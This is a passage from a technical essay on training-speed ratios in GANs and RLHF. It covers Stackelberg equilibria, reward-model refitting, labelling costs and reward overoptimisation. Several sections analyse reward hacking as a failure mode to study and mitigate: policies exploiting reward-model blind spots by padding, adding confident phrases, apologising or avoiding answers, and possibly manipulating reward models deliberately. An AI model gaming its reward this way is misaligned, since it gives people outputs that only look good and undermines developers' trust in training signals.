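If $y$ stays at 0, then $f=-x^2$ and the generator moves away from 0. But if the discriminator plays its best response, $y=-2x$, then $f=x^2$ and the generator moves back toward 0. Whether the generator returns to 0 therefore depends on how quickly the discriminator responds.

Let the generator's learning rate be 0.01 and the discriminator's $0.01\tau$, so that $\tau$ is the speed ratio. Each round makes the updates

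$$x\leftarrow x+0.01\,(2x+2y),\qquad y\leftarrow y-0.01\,\tau\,(2x+y)$$

For very small steps, the pair settles at $(0,0)$ if the coefficient matrix, with rows $(2,2)$ and $(-2\tau,-\tau)$, has a positive determinant and a negative trace. The determinant, $2\tau$, is always positive, and the trace, $2-\tau$, is negative when $\tau>2$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is slightly higher, at 2.04.

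| Speed ratio | Typical change in distance from $(0,0)$ over 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Grows by 66% |
| 2 | Grows by 2% |
| 4 | Shrinks to 38% |
| 10 | Shrinks to 1.7% |
| 50 | Shrinks to 11% |

Convergence is fastest at a ratio just under 12. Even if the discriminator responded instantly, $x$ would shrink by only 2% per round, to 13% of its starting value after 100 rounds. Above a ratio of about 204, the discriminator's own steps overshoot and the pair diverges again.

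Changing the sign of $f$ gives a game with the opposite problem. The trace becomes $\tau-2$, so $(0,0)$ is stable only when $\tau$ is below 2. The discriminator's value of $y$ at $(0,0)$ is the worst it could have, since moving it in either direction would raise the new objective. Training at equal speeds can still settle there, but making the discriminator more than twice as fast prevents it.

### What the finite-ratio theorem covers

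Fiez and Ratliff prove that the same pattern holds for zero-sum games in general, provided certain matrices of second derivatives are invertible at the resting point. A strict local minmax point is one where the discriminator is at a local maximum, and the generator is at a local minimum once the discriminator's response is taken into account. This is a local Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator leading. Each such point attracts training whenever the ratio of the discriminator's speed to the generator's is above some finite threshold. Any other resting point that attracts training at equal speeds stops doing so above some finite ratio.

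The first game also shows that the word "Nash" in Heusel and colleagues' result is too strong. The game meets their assumptions when the step sizes shrink as required, and training converges to $(0,0)$. But with $y$ fixed at 0, the generator could lower $f$ by moving in either direction, so $(0,0)$ isn't a Nash equilibrium. Fiez and Ratliff object that the Nash claim holds only if training starts near a Nash equilibrium. The distinction may not matter much for image quality. In earlier GAN experiments, Fiez and colleagues found that ordinary gradient training sometimes settled at Stackelberg points that were not Nash equilibria, and both networks performed well there.

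The threshold is hard to use in practice because calculating it requires second derivatives at a point that training hasn't reached yet. Jin and colleagues also showed in 2020 that for any ratio fixed in advance, there is a game where it fails. The theorem is local, so it doesn't rule out endless cycles elsewhere.

### Testing ratios from 1 to 8

Fiez and Ratliff trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and CelebA with four speed ratios. They started the generator's learning rate at 0.0001 in every run and multiplied it by the ratio to get the discriminator's. They also penalised steep slopes in the discriminator's score, with a weight of 1 or 10, and ran each setting three times. These are the average FID scores after 150,000 updates, using a running average of the generator's parameters:

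| Speed ratio | CIFAR-10, weight 1 | CIFAR-10, weight 10 | CelebA, weight 1 | CelebA, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.60 | 26.29 | 7.01 | 7.07 |
| 2 | 21.05 | 22.36 | 5.86 | 6.05 |
| 4 | 19.49 | 21.62 | 5.59 | 5.93 |
| 8 | 20.27 | 22.52 | 5.70 | 6.43 |

Most of the improvement came from raising the ratio from 1 to 2. A ratio of 4 was best in all four columns, and 8 was somewhat worse. At every ratio, the weaker penalty still gave better results after 150,000 updates, so the penalty mattered as well as the speeds.

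This is better evidence for a faster discriminator than the original two-rate experiments, because only the ratio changes within each column. But raising the ratio also raised the discriminator's absolute learning rate, which may have been too low at 0.0001. Fiez and Ratliff also didn't test ratios below 1, where Heusel and colleagues found their best DCGAN settings. The two studies used different architectures and optimisers, so a ratio of 4 is not a general recommendation.

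### The overtrained discriminator

A very fast discriminator can stop the generator from learning, which is a more basic problem than slow convergence. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) point out that realistic images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel combinations. The real and generated images may therefore lie on thin surfaces that hardly overlap. If so, a perfect discriminator exists that outputs 1 on every real image and 0 on every generated one. Its output is flat around both sets, so its gradient doesn't show the generator how to improve.

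Suppose an image is a single number, every real image is 0, and the generator always produces 1. With the best possible discriminator, the original objective measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is $\log 2$ whenever two distributions don't overlap, as *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) explains. If the generator improves from 1 to 0.1, the divergence is still $\log 2$. It drops to zero only when the generator produces exactly 0.

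Arjovsky and Bottou tested this by training a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, freezing the generator, and training a new discriminator from scratch. After 4,000 discriminator steps, the generator's gradient had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude. A developer using this loss therefore has to decide when to stop training the discriminator. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) explains that a poor discriminator gives the generator inaccurate feedback, while a very good one leaves it almost no gradient.

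An early remedy was to change the generator's loss from $\log(1-D)$ to $-\log D$. Here $D=\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the discriminator's raw score. The first loss has a slope of $-D$ with respect to $s$, which is close to zero when the discriminator rates an image as almost certainly fake. The second has a slope of $-(1-D)$. For $D=0.0001$, the slopes are −0.0001 and −0.9999. But the new loss can't restore a gradient if $s$ itself doesn't change with the image, and *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports that this loss makes training oscillate more.

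Other remedies keep the discriminator from separating real and generated images perfectly. Adding noise to its inputs makes the two sets overlap. *Probabilistic Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) instead fits a bell-shaped distribution to features of the real images alone, which makes perfect separation unlikely.

### Wasserstein losses and several discriminator steps

In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, and the slope of the score with respect to the image can be at most 1. The discriminator is trained to maximize the gap between the average scores of real and generated images. The largest possible gap is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that one set of images would have to move to match the other.

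In the one-number example, this distance falls from 1 to 0.1 as the generator improves. The best score is $-x$ in both cases, so the generator always gets a slope of full size toward the real images. Further training then makes the discriminator more accurate without removing the gradient. This is why Wasserstein GANs can afford several discriminator steps per generator step, as in the original WGAN-GP code. (GAN papers call this kind of discriminator a critic, but it doesn't predict future reward.)

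Several discriminator steps per generator step may be safe but unnecessary. Heusel and colleagues' version used only one, did better on both image sets and took slightly less time.

Gradient penalties also keep the discriminator from becoming too steep, but they add a loss term that grows with the slope instead of setting a fixed limit. Fiez and Ratliff illustrate the effect of these penalties with the Dirac-GAN, another example in which all real images are 0. The generator always produces a number $\theta$, and the discriminator gives each image $x$ a suspicion score of $wx$. Without a penalty, $\theta$ and $w$ circle around zero at every speed ratio, and a faster discriminator only makes them circle faster.

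Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}w^2$ makes the pair settle at any ratio. Near zero, its distance from the resting point shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\lambda$ is the real part of the smaller root in

$$\lambda=\mathrm{Re}\,\frac{\tau\mu-\sqrt{\tau^2\mu^2-\tau}}{2}$$

With $\mu=0.3$, ratios of 1, 4, 8 and 16 give convergence rates of 0.15, 0.60, 1.20 and 1.07, so 8 is the best of these ratios. With $\mu=1$, the rate is 0.5 at a ratio of 1, and any higher ratio slows convergence. A stronger penalty therefore reduces the benefit of a higher ratio. Fiez and Ratliff prove more generally that gradient penalties make a GAN locally stable at every ratio, assuming among other things that the generator can match the real data exactly.

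### What changes with a reward model

The finite-ratio theorem doesn't apply to RLHF because RLHF isn't zero-sum. A policy that uses only the first-order approximation may miss the Stackelberg equilibrium no matter how fast the reward model learns, as it does in the padding game.

Overtraining a reward model also differs from overtraining a discriminator. People disagree about which reply is better, so a reward model that predicts their choices correctly can't perfectly separate good replies from bad ones. But when each pair has only one label, a large reward model can memorise the labels and keep widening the gaps between scores. The main danger is then confident scores based on little evidence, and limiting the model's slope wouldn't add any evidence.

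A reward model also lacks the discriminator's unlimited supply of correct labels. If a policy takes 10,000 steps and its reward model takes five steps for each of them, with 64 new comparisons per step, training would need 3.2 million comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts. Developers could reuse old comparisons, but these would be out of date. They could also have another language model label new ones, but the reward model would then learn that model's mistakes.

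The two networks also have different targets. A discriminator rewards imitation, so it can penalise an answer for being clearer than any of its human examples, while a reward model trained on human approval can reward that answer. The reward model can also reward flattery if labellers like it, even when a discriminator given honest examples could have detected the difference between flattery and honesty. Refitting such a reward model more often would teach it the labellers' mistake sooner.

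## The argument for a faster reward model, premise by premise

A GAN's training program can retrain the discriminator at every step on fresh, correctly labelled images. The argument for a fast reward model assumes that developers can do much the same with human preferences. It has five premises:

1. The slower learner leads, so a slow policy always faces a reward model that has adapted to it.
2. A reward model makes its worst errors on the kinds of output the policy has moved to since the last fit.
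3. Fitting a reward model is a supervised learning problem, which developers can solve quickly.
4. Labels on current outputs arrive as fast as the policy moves.
5. Those labels are correct and independent of both learners.

If all five hold, developers should make the reward model fast and the policy slow.

The first premise follows from what commitment requires, and Rajeswaran and colleagues treat it as the key to solving a Stackelberg game. But it only links each learner's speed to its role as leader or follower, so the other four premises have to give the reasons for wanting the policy to lead.

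### Errors that refitting can't remove

Premise 2 is true of errors caused by missing data, because new labels on the policy's current outputs correct them. Other errors come from what the reward model cannot represent, and these can remain after any number of refits.

Suppose the policy's replies beat a reference policy's 70% of the time because they are better organised. The reward model can't represent organisation, but it can count confident phrases, and the policy's replies contain three more of them. The best Bradley–Terry fit matches the 70% win rate by giving each phrase $\ln(0.7/0.3)/3$, or 0.28 points, so the policy adds more phrases. If the reward model stays frozen, another 27 phrases would raise the score by 7.6 points. If the developers refit it then and labellers still prefer the policy's replies 70% of the time, each phrase is worth only 0.028 points, and the policy's total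 advantage returns to its original 0.85 points.

Refitting therefore cancels the inflated score, which is a benefit of a faster reward model. But as in the padding game, the weight on confident phrases stays positive, so the policy is still rewarded for adding more of them until labellers start to mind.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that refitting can make things worse through a loop they call "alignment collapse," in which the policy exploits a blind spot in the reward model and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces the error. In a small simulation, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space where true usefulness had a single sharp peak, and a small neural network learned the reward. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 gradient steps and the reward model then trained on the latest 50 outputs. The policy first moved toward the peak and then drifted away. Giving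 the reward model more capacity could improve the result substantially.

The reward model was refit only once every 15 policy steps, so this did not test a very fast one. But Gauthier and colleagues also analyse an idealised case in which a linear reward model responds exactly. It still has a suboptimal equilibrium, so extra speed would not help there. Developers can check for this problem by fitting the reward model to some current outputs and testing it on others. If it still predicts the labels badly after enough training on enough data, it probably needs more capacity or better features rather than more frequent refits.

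### How hard is the supervised problem?

With the policy held still, fitting a reward model to comparisons is ordinary classification. If developers train only the final layer and penalise large weights, there is exactly one best fit, and it is easy to find. (Premise 3 doesn't cover judges that developers train by reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict.)

A large network can usually reach its best fit to the data in many different ways. If every extra 100 words in the replies so far came with one extra citation, a reward model that gives a point per citation would fit the comparisons as well as one that gives a point per 100 words. But the two models would score long replies without citations differently, and nobody has labelled any replies of that kind.

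This disagreement is less serious when the policy changes slowly. Policy-gradient training uses only the scores of replies that the policy writes, and the two models agree on those. Once the policy starts to write long replies without citations, new labels can show which model is wrong, but a fast policy might write thousands of these replies before that happens.

The lack of a unique fit is a bigger problem for a policy with foresight, which has to predict how the best fit will move. Gauthier and colleagues assume that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a single best fit, but acknowledge that strong convexity doesn't hold globally for large neural reward models. The reverse order has an advantage because the KL penalty gives the policy a single best response. Shen and colleagues prove that this response is unique even in tasks with many steps, if there are finitely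 many states and actions and the policy can take any form.

Fitting recent outputs quickly can also make the reward model forget what it learned from earlier ones. Once the policy stops insulting people, new comparisons contain no insults, so the prediction error no longer keeps their score low. If the reward model initially scores an insult at −3, and regularisation shrinks that score by 10% at each refit, the score is only −0.36 after 20 refits.

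Forgetting can correct itself, because a policy that starts insulting people again will produce new comparisons containing insults. But relying on this is a poor defence against rare but serious failures. It is better to include some old comparisons in every refit, though not so many that they outweigh the new ones.

Narrow data may also have contributed to the drift in Gauthier and colleagues' simulation. The 50 stored outputs came from only the last ten rounds, and the random variation in the policy's choices shrank from 0.1 to 0.001 during training. By the end, the outputs must have been nearly identical. A reward model can learn the score at one point from such data, but little about which direction would improve it.

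### Labels at the speed of the policy

Premise 4 is the hardest to satisfy with human labels. A labeller who spends 90 seconds on each comparison makes 40 an hour. If the policy takes one step a minute and the reward model needs 64 new comparisons per step, the developers need 96 labellers working at once.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, describe carefully curated preference data as expensive and prone to labelling noise. Their method makes the policy the leader, but the follower is a worst-case distribution of preferences near the observed one, so the policy has to perform well even if some labels are wrong.

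Even research on the order of learning often avoids human labels. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) says that human preferences would have been ideal for its experiments but are hard to get, so it used simulated teachers that sometimes made mistakes or judged short-sightedly. Shen and colleagues, working on Atari games, took their labels from the true game score, and Gauthier and colleagues took theirs from a language model. None of these experiments tests whether people could label fast enough.

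Developers could respond by slowing the policy down. Eight labellers could supply 64 comparisons every 12 minutes, so 1,000 policy steps would take 200 hours instead of about 17. That may be acceptable for a final round of training, but expensive hardware would be idle for most of that time.

Developers could also refit the reward model only after the policy has drifted by a set amount, measured by its KL divergence from the policy at the last refit. If that takes 50 steps, at one step a minute, the eight labellers can make about 270 comparisons between refits. Whether that is enough depends on how much labellers disagree and how many kinds of prompt the comparisons must cover. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible when the task is narrow and the policy moves slowly.

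### Correct and independent labels

A language-model judge can label thousands of comparisons an hour, so premise 4 can hold if one supplies the labels, but premise 5 is then in doubt. In Gauthier and colleagues' language-model experiment, the judge and the policy were both from the Llama-3.2-1B family. Related models may miss the same errors, and a judge can also share errors with the reward model it trains.

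Suppose the reward model and the judge each get 20% of comparisons wrong. If their errors are independent, the judge gives the right label on 80% of the comparisons that the reward model gets wrong. If their errors instead overlap so that the judge also gets three-quarters of those comparisons wrong, it can correct only the remaining quarter. The judge is 80% accurate overall in both cases, so its overall accuracy doesn't show how useful it will be for refitting. The policy may make the problem worse by learning to write more of the replies that both models overrate.

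Developers can use a judge from a different model family and ask people to check a sample of replies that both the judge and the reward model rate highly. Checking only replies on which the two disagree would miss their shared errors.

A frozen judge also effectively leads both learners. However fast the reward model adapts, it is learning to predict the judge's fixed preferences, and if it succeeds, the policy ends up optimising for them. The reward model still follows the policy, but the judge's preferences were set before either learner moved, so the arrangement has much in common with training against a fixed reward.

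Human labellers can misreport their preferences to steer the policy toward what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that under existing methods a single such labeller can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with the group's welfare. A method that removes the incentive to misreport must, in the worst case, do $k$ times worse than the best policy, where $k$ is the number of labellers. Slower learning gives developers more time to notice suspicious labels before the policy acts on them, though it doesn't remove the incentive.

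Labellers can answer honestly and still produce labels that no score fits. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which three equal groups of labellers rank three replies A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. If the data leave out the comparison between C and A, a Bradley–Terry model ranks A highest, but leaving out a different comparison can change the ranking.

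A fast reward model could send the policy around this cycle. While the policy mostly produces A, most comparisons between different replies involve A, and the best fit scores C about 0.69 points above A and B about 0.69 below. If the policy then takes a large step toward C, the next fit scores B highest, and after the policy moves to B, the fit scores A highest again. Small policy steps and a KL penalty can damp the cycle. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons would give A, B and C the same score, so it would not push the policy toward any of them.

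### Putting the reward model on top

The opposite case starts from the fact that developers release the policy, not the reward model, so they could judge a reward model by the policy it produces after training. Choosing a reward model by that standard is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the upper level (the leader) makes a choice and the lower level (the follower) solves its own problem given that choice.

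With $J$ for the policy's objective and $L$ for the reward model's error, as before, the two nested problems are:

| | Policy on top | Reward model on top |
|---|---|---|
| Upper level | $\max_\theta\,J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$ | $\min_\phi\,L(\theta^*(\phi),\phi)$ |
| Lower level | $\phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi L(\theta,\phi)$ | $\theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_\theta J(\theta,\phi)$ |
| Faster learner | Reward model | Policy |

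Gauthier and colleagues attribute the version with the policy at the upper level to STA-RLHF, a 2024 method by Makar-Limanov and colleagues that solves the problem with nested gradients. Chakraborty and colleagues and Shen and colleagues put the reward model at the upper level instead. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* uses neither arrangement because its game is between two policies.

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that standard RLHF fits the reward model to the wrong objective. It treats the comparisons as given, although a different reward would have produced a different policy and therefore different comparisons. Their leader's gradient includes this effect:

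$$\frac{dL}{d\phi}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi}+\left(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}$$

Ordinary reward-model training uses only the first term.

Their algorithm takes $K$ policy-gradient steps under the current reward, estimates both terms, and then takes one reward step. In the analysis, each policy step shrinks a bound on the squared distance from the best policy by a constant factor. If that factor is 0.9, it takes 44 steps to reduce the bound to 1% of its original size. After $T$ reward updates, the average squared gradient of the upper objective is at most proportional to $1/T$.

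This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Each reward must have a unique best policy, and the policy gradient must be able to find it. The second term also requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the policy's objective, and the analysis assumes developers can calculate all these derivatives exactly. For a language model, that is no easier than the inversion a policy with foresight needs.

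Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on a simulated walking robot and two robot-arm tasks, opening a door and pressing a button. They compared it with PEBBLE, an earlier method that alternates between learning a reward and training a policy, and with a version of PEBBLE that also used unlabelled data. The new method performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward and reduced the number of samples needed by up to 63%. At 500,000 environment steps, its robot had learned to open the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck.

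These results support accounting for the policy's response. They don't show that a slower reward model is better in general, because the experiments compared whole algorithms and didn't vary the speed ratio within one.

### Replacing the lower level with a penalty

Shen and colleagues avoid second derivatives by adding a penalty to the upper objective. Let $V_\phi(\theta)$ be the return that policy $\theta$ earns under reward $\phi$, including any regularisation. One version of their method minimises

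$$L(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\Big[\max_{\theta'}V_\phi(\theta')-V_\phi(\theta)\Big]$$

The bracket measures how far the policy is from the best one for the current reward, and is zero when the policy is optimal. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the policy closer to that optimum. For instance, if the upper objective stays between −1 and 1 and the policy must come within 0.01 of the best return, $\lambda=200$ is large enough when the penalised problem is solved exactly. But once $\lambda$ is large, the largest safe step size shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so greater precision slows training.

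In each round, the algorithm trains a helper policy until it is nearly optimal for the current reward, then updates the reward and the main policy together with the same step size. The reward model leads because the helper adapts quickly to it, and the main policy can move slowly. Comparing the learning rates of the main policy and the reward model would therefore give the wrong impression of which learner leads.

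The penalty also affects the reward directly, raising the scores of what the main policy does and lowering the scores of what the helper does until the main policy is close to optimal. This part of the update uses no human labels, because people's preferences enter only through $L$.

Shen and colleagues compared their penalty method with Christiano and colleagues' older method on three Atari games. On Seaquest, the two reached similar final scores, but the older method was less stable. On BeamRider and MsPacman, the penalty method did better and was comparable to an agent trained on the true game score. As with PARL, the experiments compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of speed.

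In one special case, the two learners reduce to one. With one-step tasks, a KL penalty and a policy that can represent any distribution, the best policy has an exact formula in terms of the reward. Turning the formula around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x$$

The last term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. Substituting the formula into the loss leaves only the policy to train, so there is no speed ratio to choose. Shen and colleagues point out that the resulting objective is almost the same as that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses a fixed dataset, while their objective uses comparisons of the current policy's outputs.

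### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning is a clearer case for a fast policy. It infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour rather than from comparisons. The upper-level problem is to find the reward whose optimal policy makes the expert's choices most probable, and the lower-level problem is to find that policy.

In a one-step task with a bonus for varied choices, the optimal policy chooses reply $y$ with probability $\pi_r(y)=e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If experts choose $y$ with frequency $d(y)$, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

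$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r(y)}=\frac{d(y)-\pi_r(y)}{\beta}$$

The reward for a reply rises if experts choose it more often than the policy does, and falls if they choose it less often. If experts choose a concise reply over a long one 70% of the time, learning stops when the policy also chooses it 70% of the time, with the concise reply's reward about $0.85\beta$ higher than the long one's.

This works only if the policy keeps up with the reward. If we freeze the policy at 50% concise replies while the reward keeps learning from the difference, the difference stays at 20 percentage points and the concise reply's score rises without limit. Unless some other term limits the scores, the reward has no best response to a fixed policy, so it cannot be the fast follower. By contrast, a reward model fitted to comparisons usually has a finite best score gap for a fixed policy, provided labellers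 sometimes disagree.

The expert data here never go stale, because the experts' behaviour doesn't depend on the policy. Premises 2 and 4 concern labels on outputs that change as the policy trains, so they give no reason to reverse the order here.

### Accuracy or quality

The two camps disagree partly because they optimise different things. A fast reward model is accurate on the current policy's outputs, while an upper-level reward model is chosen for its effects on the eventual policy. But in the RLHF versions of PARL and the penalty method, the upper level still measures how well the reward model predicts labels on the eventual policy's outputs, not how good those outputs are.

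The difference can be large even when a prompt has only two possible replies. Suppose, in an example that comes from neither paper, that labellers prefer the good reply to the bad one 95% of the time. When both replies in a pair are the same, the label is a coin flip. The reference policy writes each reply half the time, and $\beta=1$, so a policy trained on a score gap of $g$ writes the good reply with probability $\sigma(g)$. The accurate gap is $\ln 19$, or 2.94.

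| What the leader optimises | Score gap | Good replies |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's score, with an accurate reward model below | 2.94 | 95% |
| Prediction of labels on the eventual policy's outputs | 1.16 | 76% |
| Share of good replies from the eventual policy | As large as possible | Close to 100% |

(The first row fixes the bad reply's score at zero.)

In the second row, the reward model understates the gap, so the policy keeps writing some bad replies. At the accurate gap, about 90% of pairs contain two identical replies, whose labels are impossible to predict, and the average loss is 0.65. At a gap of 1.16, the worse policy produces identical replies in only 64% of pairs, so the reward model predicts labels better and the average loss falls to 0.56.

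Leaving out identical pairs fixes this example, but pairs of different, equally good replies could create a similar incentive. The robot results suggest that this incentive need not dominate in practice. Still, the incentive is a reason to be careful about describing the RLHF version of PARL as choosing rewards for the quality of the final policy.

A leader that does aim for quality may choose an inaccurate reward model on purpose. In the padding game, it could set the weight on length just below zero. The policy would then add no padding, but the reward model's error would rise to 0.50, higher than in any of the equilibria described earlier.

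Both frameworks include versions that aim for quality directly. PARL's general form lets the designer evaluate the policy by a separate measure. Shen and colleagues' version is reward shaping, in which the designer creates a reward that is easier to learn from and judges the resulting policy by the original one. For example, a robot that earns a point only for reaching the end of a maze might learn faster if it also earned something for each correct turn. The designer would still judge it by whether it reached the end.

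RLHF has no original reward to score a policy with, so people would have to evaluate the final policy for each reward model the developers wanted to try. If training a policy to convergence takes a day, 100 reward updates take more than three months, not counting the time people need to read the replies.

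## Language-model rewards that stay fixed while the policy learns

Choosing a reward model by the policy it produces could take a hundred reward updates, each followed by a full policy training run. In practice, developers who use the fast-policy order either freeze the reward model before training the policy, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or update it a handful of times and train the policy for a long time between updates.

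### How a small error takes over

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy under a frozen reward model multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score for that reply, and rescales the results to sum to one. The advantage of an overrated reply therefore grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. Suppose the reference model apologises instead of answering once in 10,000 replies, and the reward model scores an apology 2 points above any answer. The policy's best response is then as follows:

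| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of apologies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 69% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.99% |

Ordinary testing would probably miss this error, since a test set of 5,000 comparisons would include about one apology. Training might also look healthy at first, because a policy that samples 256 replies per step would initially write an apology only about once every 39 steps. But each high score for an apology makes the next one more likely.

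### The rise and fall of true quality

According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model improves true quality for a while, but overoptimisation often follows.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between replies, and then trained policies against these frozen models. If $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score followed

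$$R(d)=d\,(A-B\ln d)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fitted constants. (The formula fails very close to the start, where it has an infinite slope.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{A/B-1}$, where the gain in gold score is $Bd^*$. The whole gain is gone by $d=e\,d^*$, when the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Larger reward models had a smaller $B$ and about the same $A$. With $A=0.5$, for example, lowering $B$ from 0.15 to just 0.14 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 106 to 171 and raises the gain from 1.55 to 1.83. More comparisons also helped, but extra passes through the same comparisons did not. Policy size had little effect on where the peak came, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

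Gao and colleagues relate the two constants to different kinds of error. Some errors are like random noise in the scores of familiar replies. If true quality has a variance of 1 and the noise is independent and normally distributed with a variance of 0.25, selecting for a high score raises true quality by 80% of the apparent gain, on average. Such noise makes progress slower than it looks but can't make quality fall. Quality falls mainly because of errors on replies unlike the training data, and these errors affect $B$.

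The experiment leaves out labelling mistakes, an important source of error, because the gold model's choices were correct by definition. Human labellers may prefer a reply that only looks right. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, though they did not expect the models they tested to be capable of this.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation in methods such as DPO too, fitting the same formula with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. These methods have no separate reward model, so a fixed set of comparisons is enough to cause the problem. Correcting for length did not remove it and may have made it worse.

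*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticizes earlier research for often taking the reward model as given, without asking how far a policy can safely drift for a given amount of preference data. It treats the policy's drift and the preference data as two separate budgets. Freezing a reward model fixes the data budget before anyone knows how far the policy will drift.

A frozen score can also make not answering the best strategy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a policy for legal reasoning on a score based on surface features. On 84 held-out questions, the share of replies in the required answer format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounted for the entire drop in accuracy. Accuracy rose by 10 points on the few questions the policy still answered. The paper proves that noncommittal replies are optimal under any such score that doesn't penalise them.

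### Labels from the start of training only

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the beginning instead of throughout training. They used 700 simulated labels and five runs for each robot task, and 5,500 simulated labels and three runs for most Atari games.

The policies trained against a fixed reward network did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the outdated reward network, which had captured only part of the true reward. They conclude that people need to give feedback during training.

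This is good evidence against relying on labels from an untrained policy, which has rarely won a point in Pong, but weaker evidence against freezing a reward model in general. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from supervised policies that could already write competent replies, so its reward model was trained on more of the behaviour it later scored.

The experiment also doesn't show that labels must arrive at a constant rate. In their normal method, Christiano and colleagues made the rate inversely proportional to the number of steps taken, so they collected roughly as many new labels during the policy's second million steps as during the next two million.

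### Training in rounds

Training in rounds falls between using a frozen reward model and labelling continuously. Developers refit the reward model on new labels before each long policy run.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is higher by

$$B\,d\,\ln k$$

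A second round adds $0.69Bd$, a third adds $0.41Bd$ and a fourth adds $0.29Bd$. This assumes that the constants stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

Wolf and colleagues ran the closest test so far, a four-round experiment that compared ways of reusing labels, reward models and policies.

| What carries over | Options | Main result |
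|---|---|---|
| Labels | Latest round, a sample of all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best |
| Reward models | Latest model, mean score, lowest score, or averaged parameters | Little benefit from combining small models |
| Policy | Original supervised policy, a blend, or the previous policy | The original was the safest start |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model stayed above zero at similar distances, whichever labels the reward model used. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. That pattern resembles the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the policy restarts mean the distances can't be summed across rounds, and the rounds were long enough for policies to pass their peak gold scores.

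Gao and colleagues' data experiments suggest one reason keeping all the labels helped so much. Their reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Wolf and colleagues collected 1,000 per round, so the version that kept all the labels had 2,000 by the second round, while the other two versions stayed at 1,000. The threshold may be different for Wolf and colleagues' models.

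Combining old reward models was less useful than combining the data. Averaging their scores or parameters made little difference when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one nearly matched the results from pooled labels by the fourth round, but both methods require running several reward models during policy training.

The policy's starting point mattered most when a round had gone badly. When each round started from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a mix of the parameters from the beginning and end of the previous round led to steady improvement on average, but badly overoptimised runs couldn't recover.

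Discarding 6,000 steps of training can be worthwhile because a language model that has lost variety may not be able to move back toward a best response. Zrnic and colleagues' theory of strategic classification seems to support the opposite choice, since the faster side there does better to continue from where it finished, but the agents in that theory can always move back toward a best response.

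### What the rounds converge to

Wolf and colleagues relate this process to performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they are later tested on. They call a reward model performatively stable if refitting it after a policy has trained against it gives the same reward model.

A stable reward model is not necessarily the best leader. In the earlier example with one good reply and one bad one, the accurate score gap of 2.94 is stable because refitting recovers it whatever mix of the two replies the policy produces. A reward model at the upper level, trained to predict labels on the eventual policy's replies, would end up with a gap of 1.16. Refitting in rounds does not account for how the reward affects future data, so it is another case of leading without foresight.

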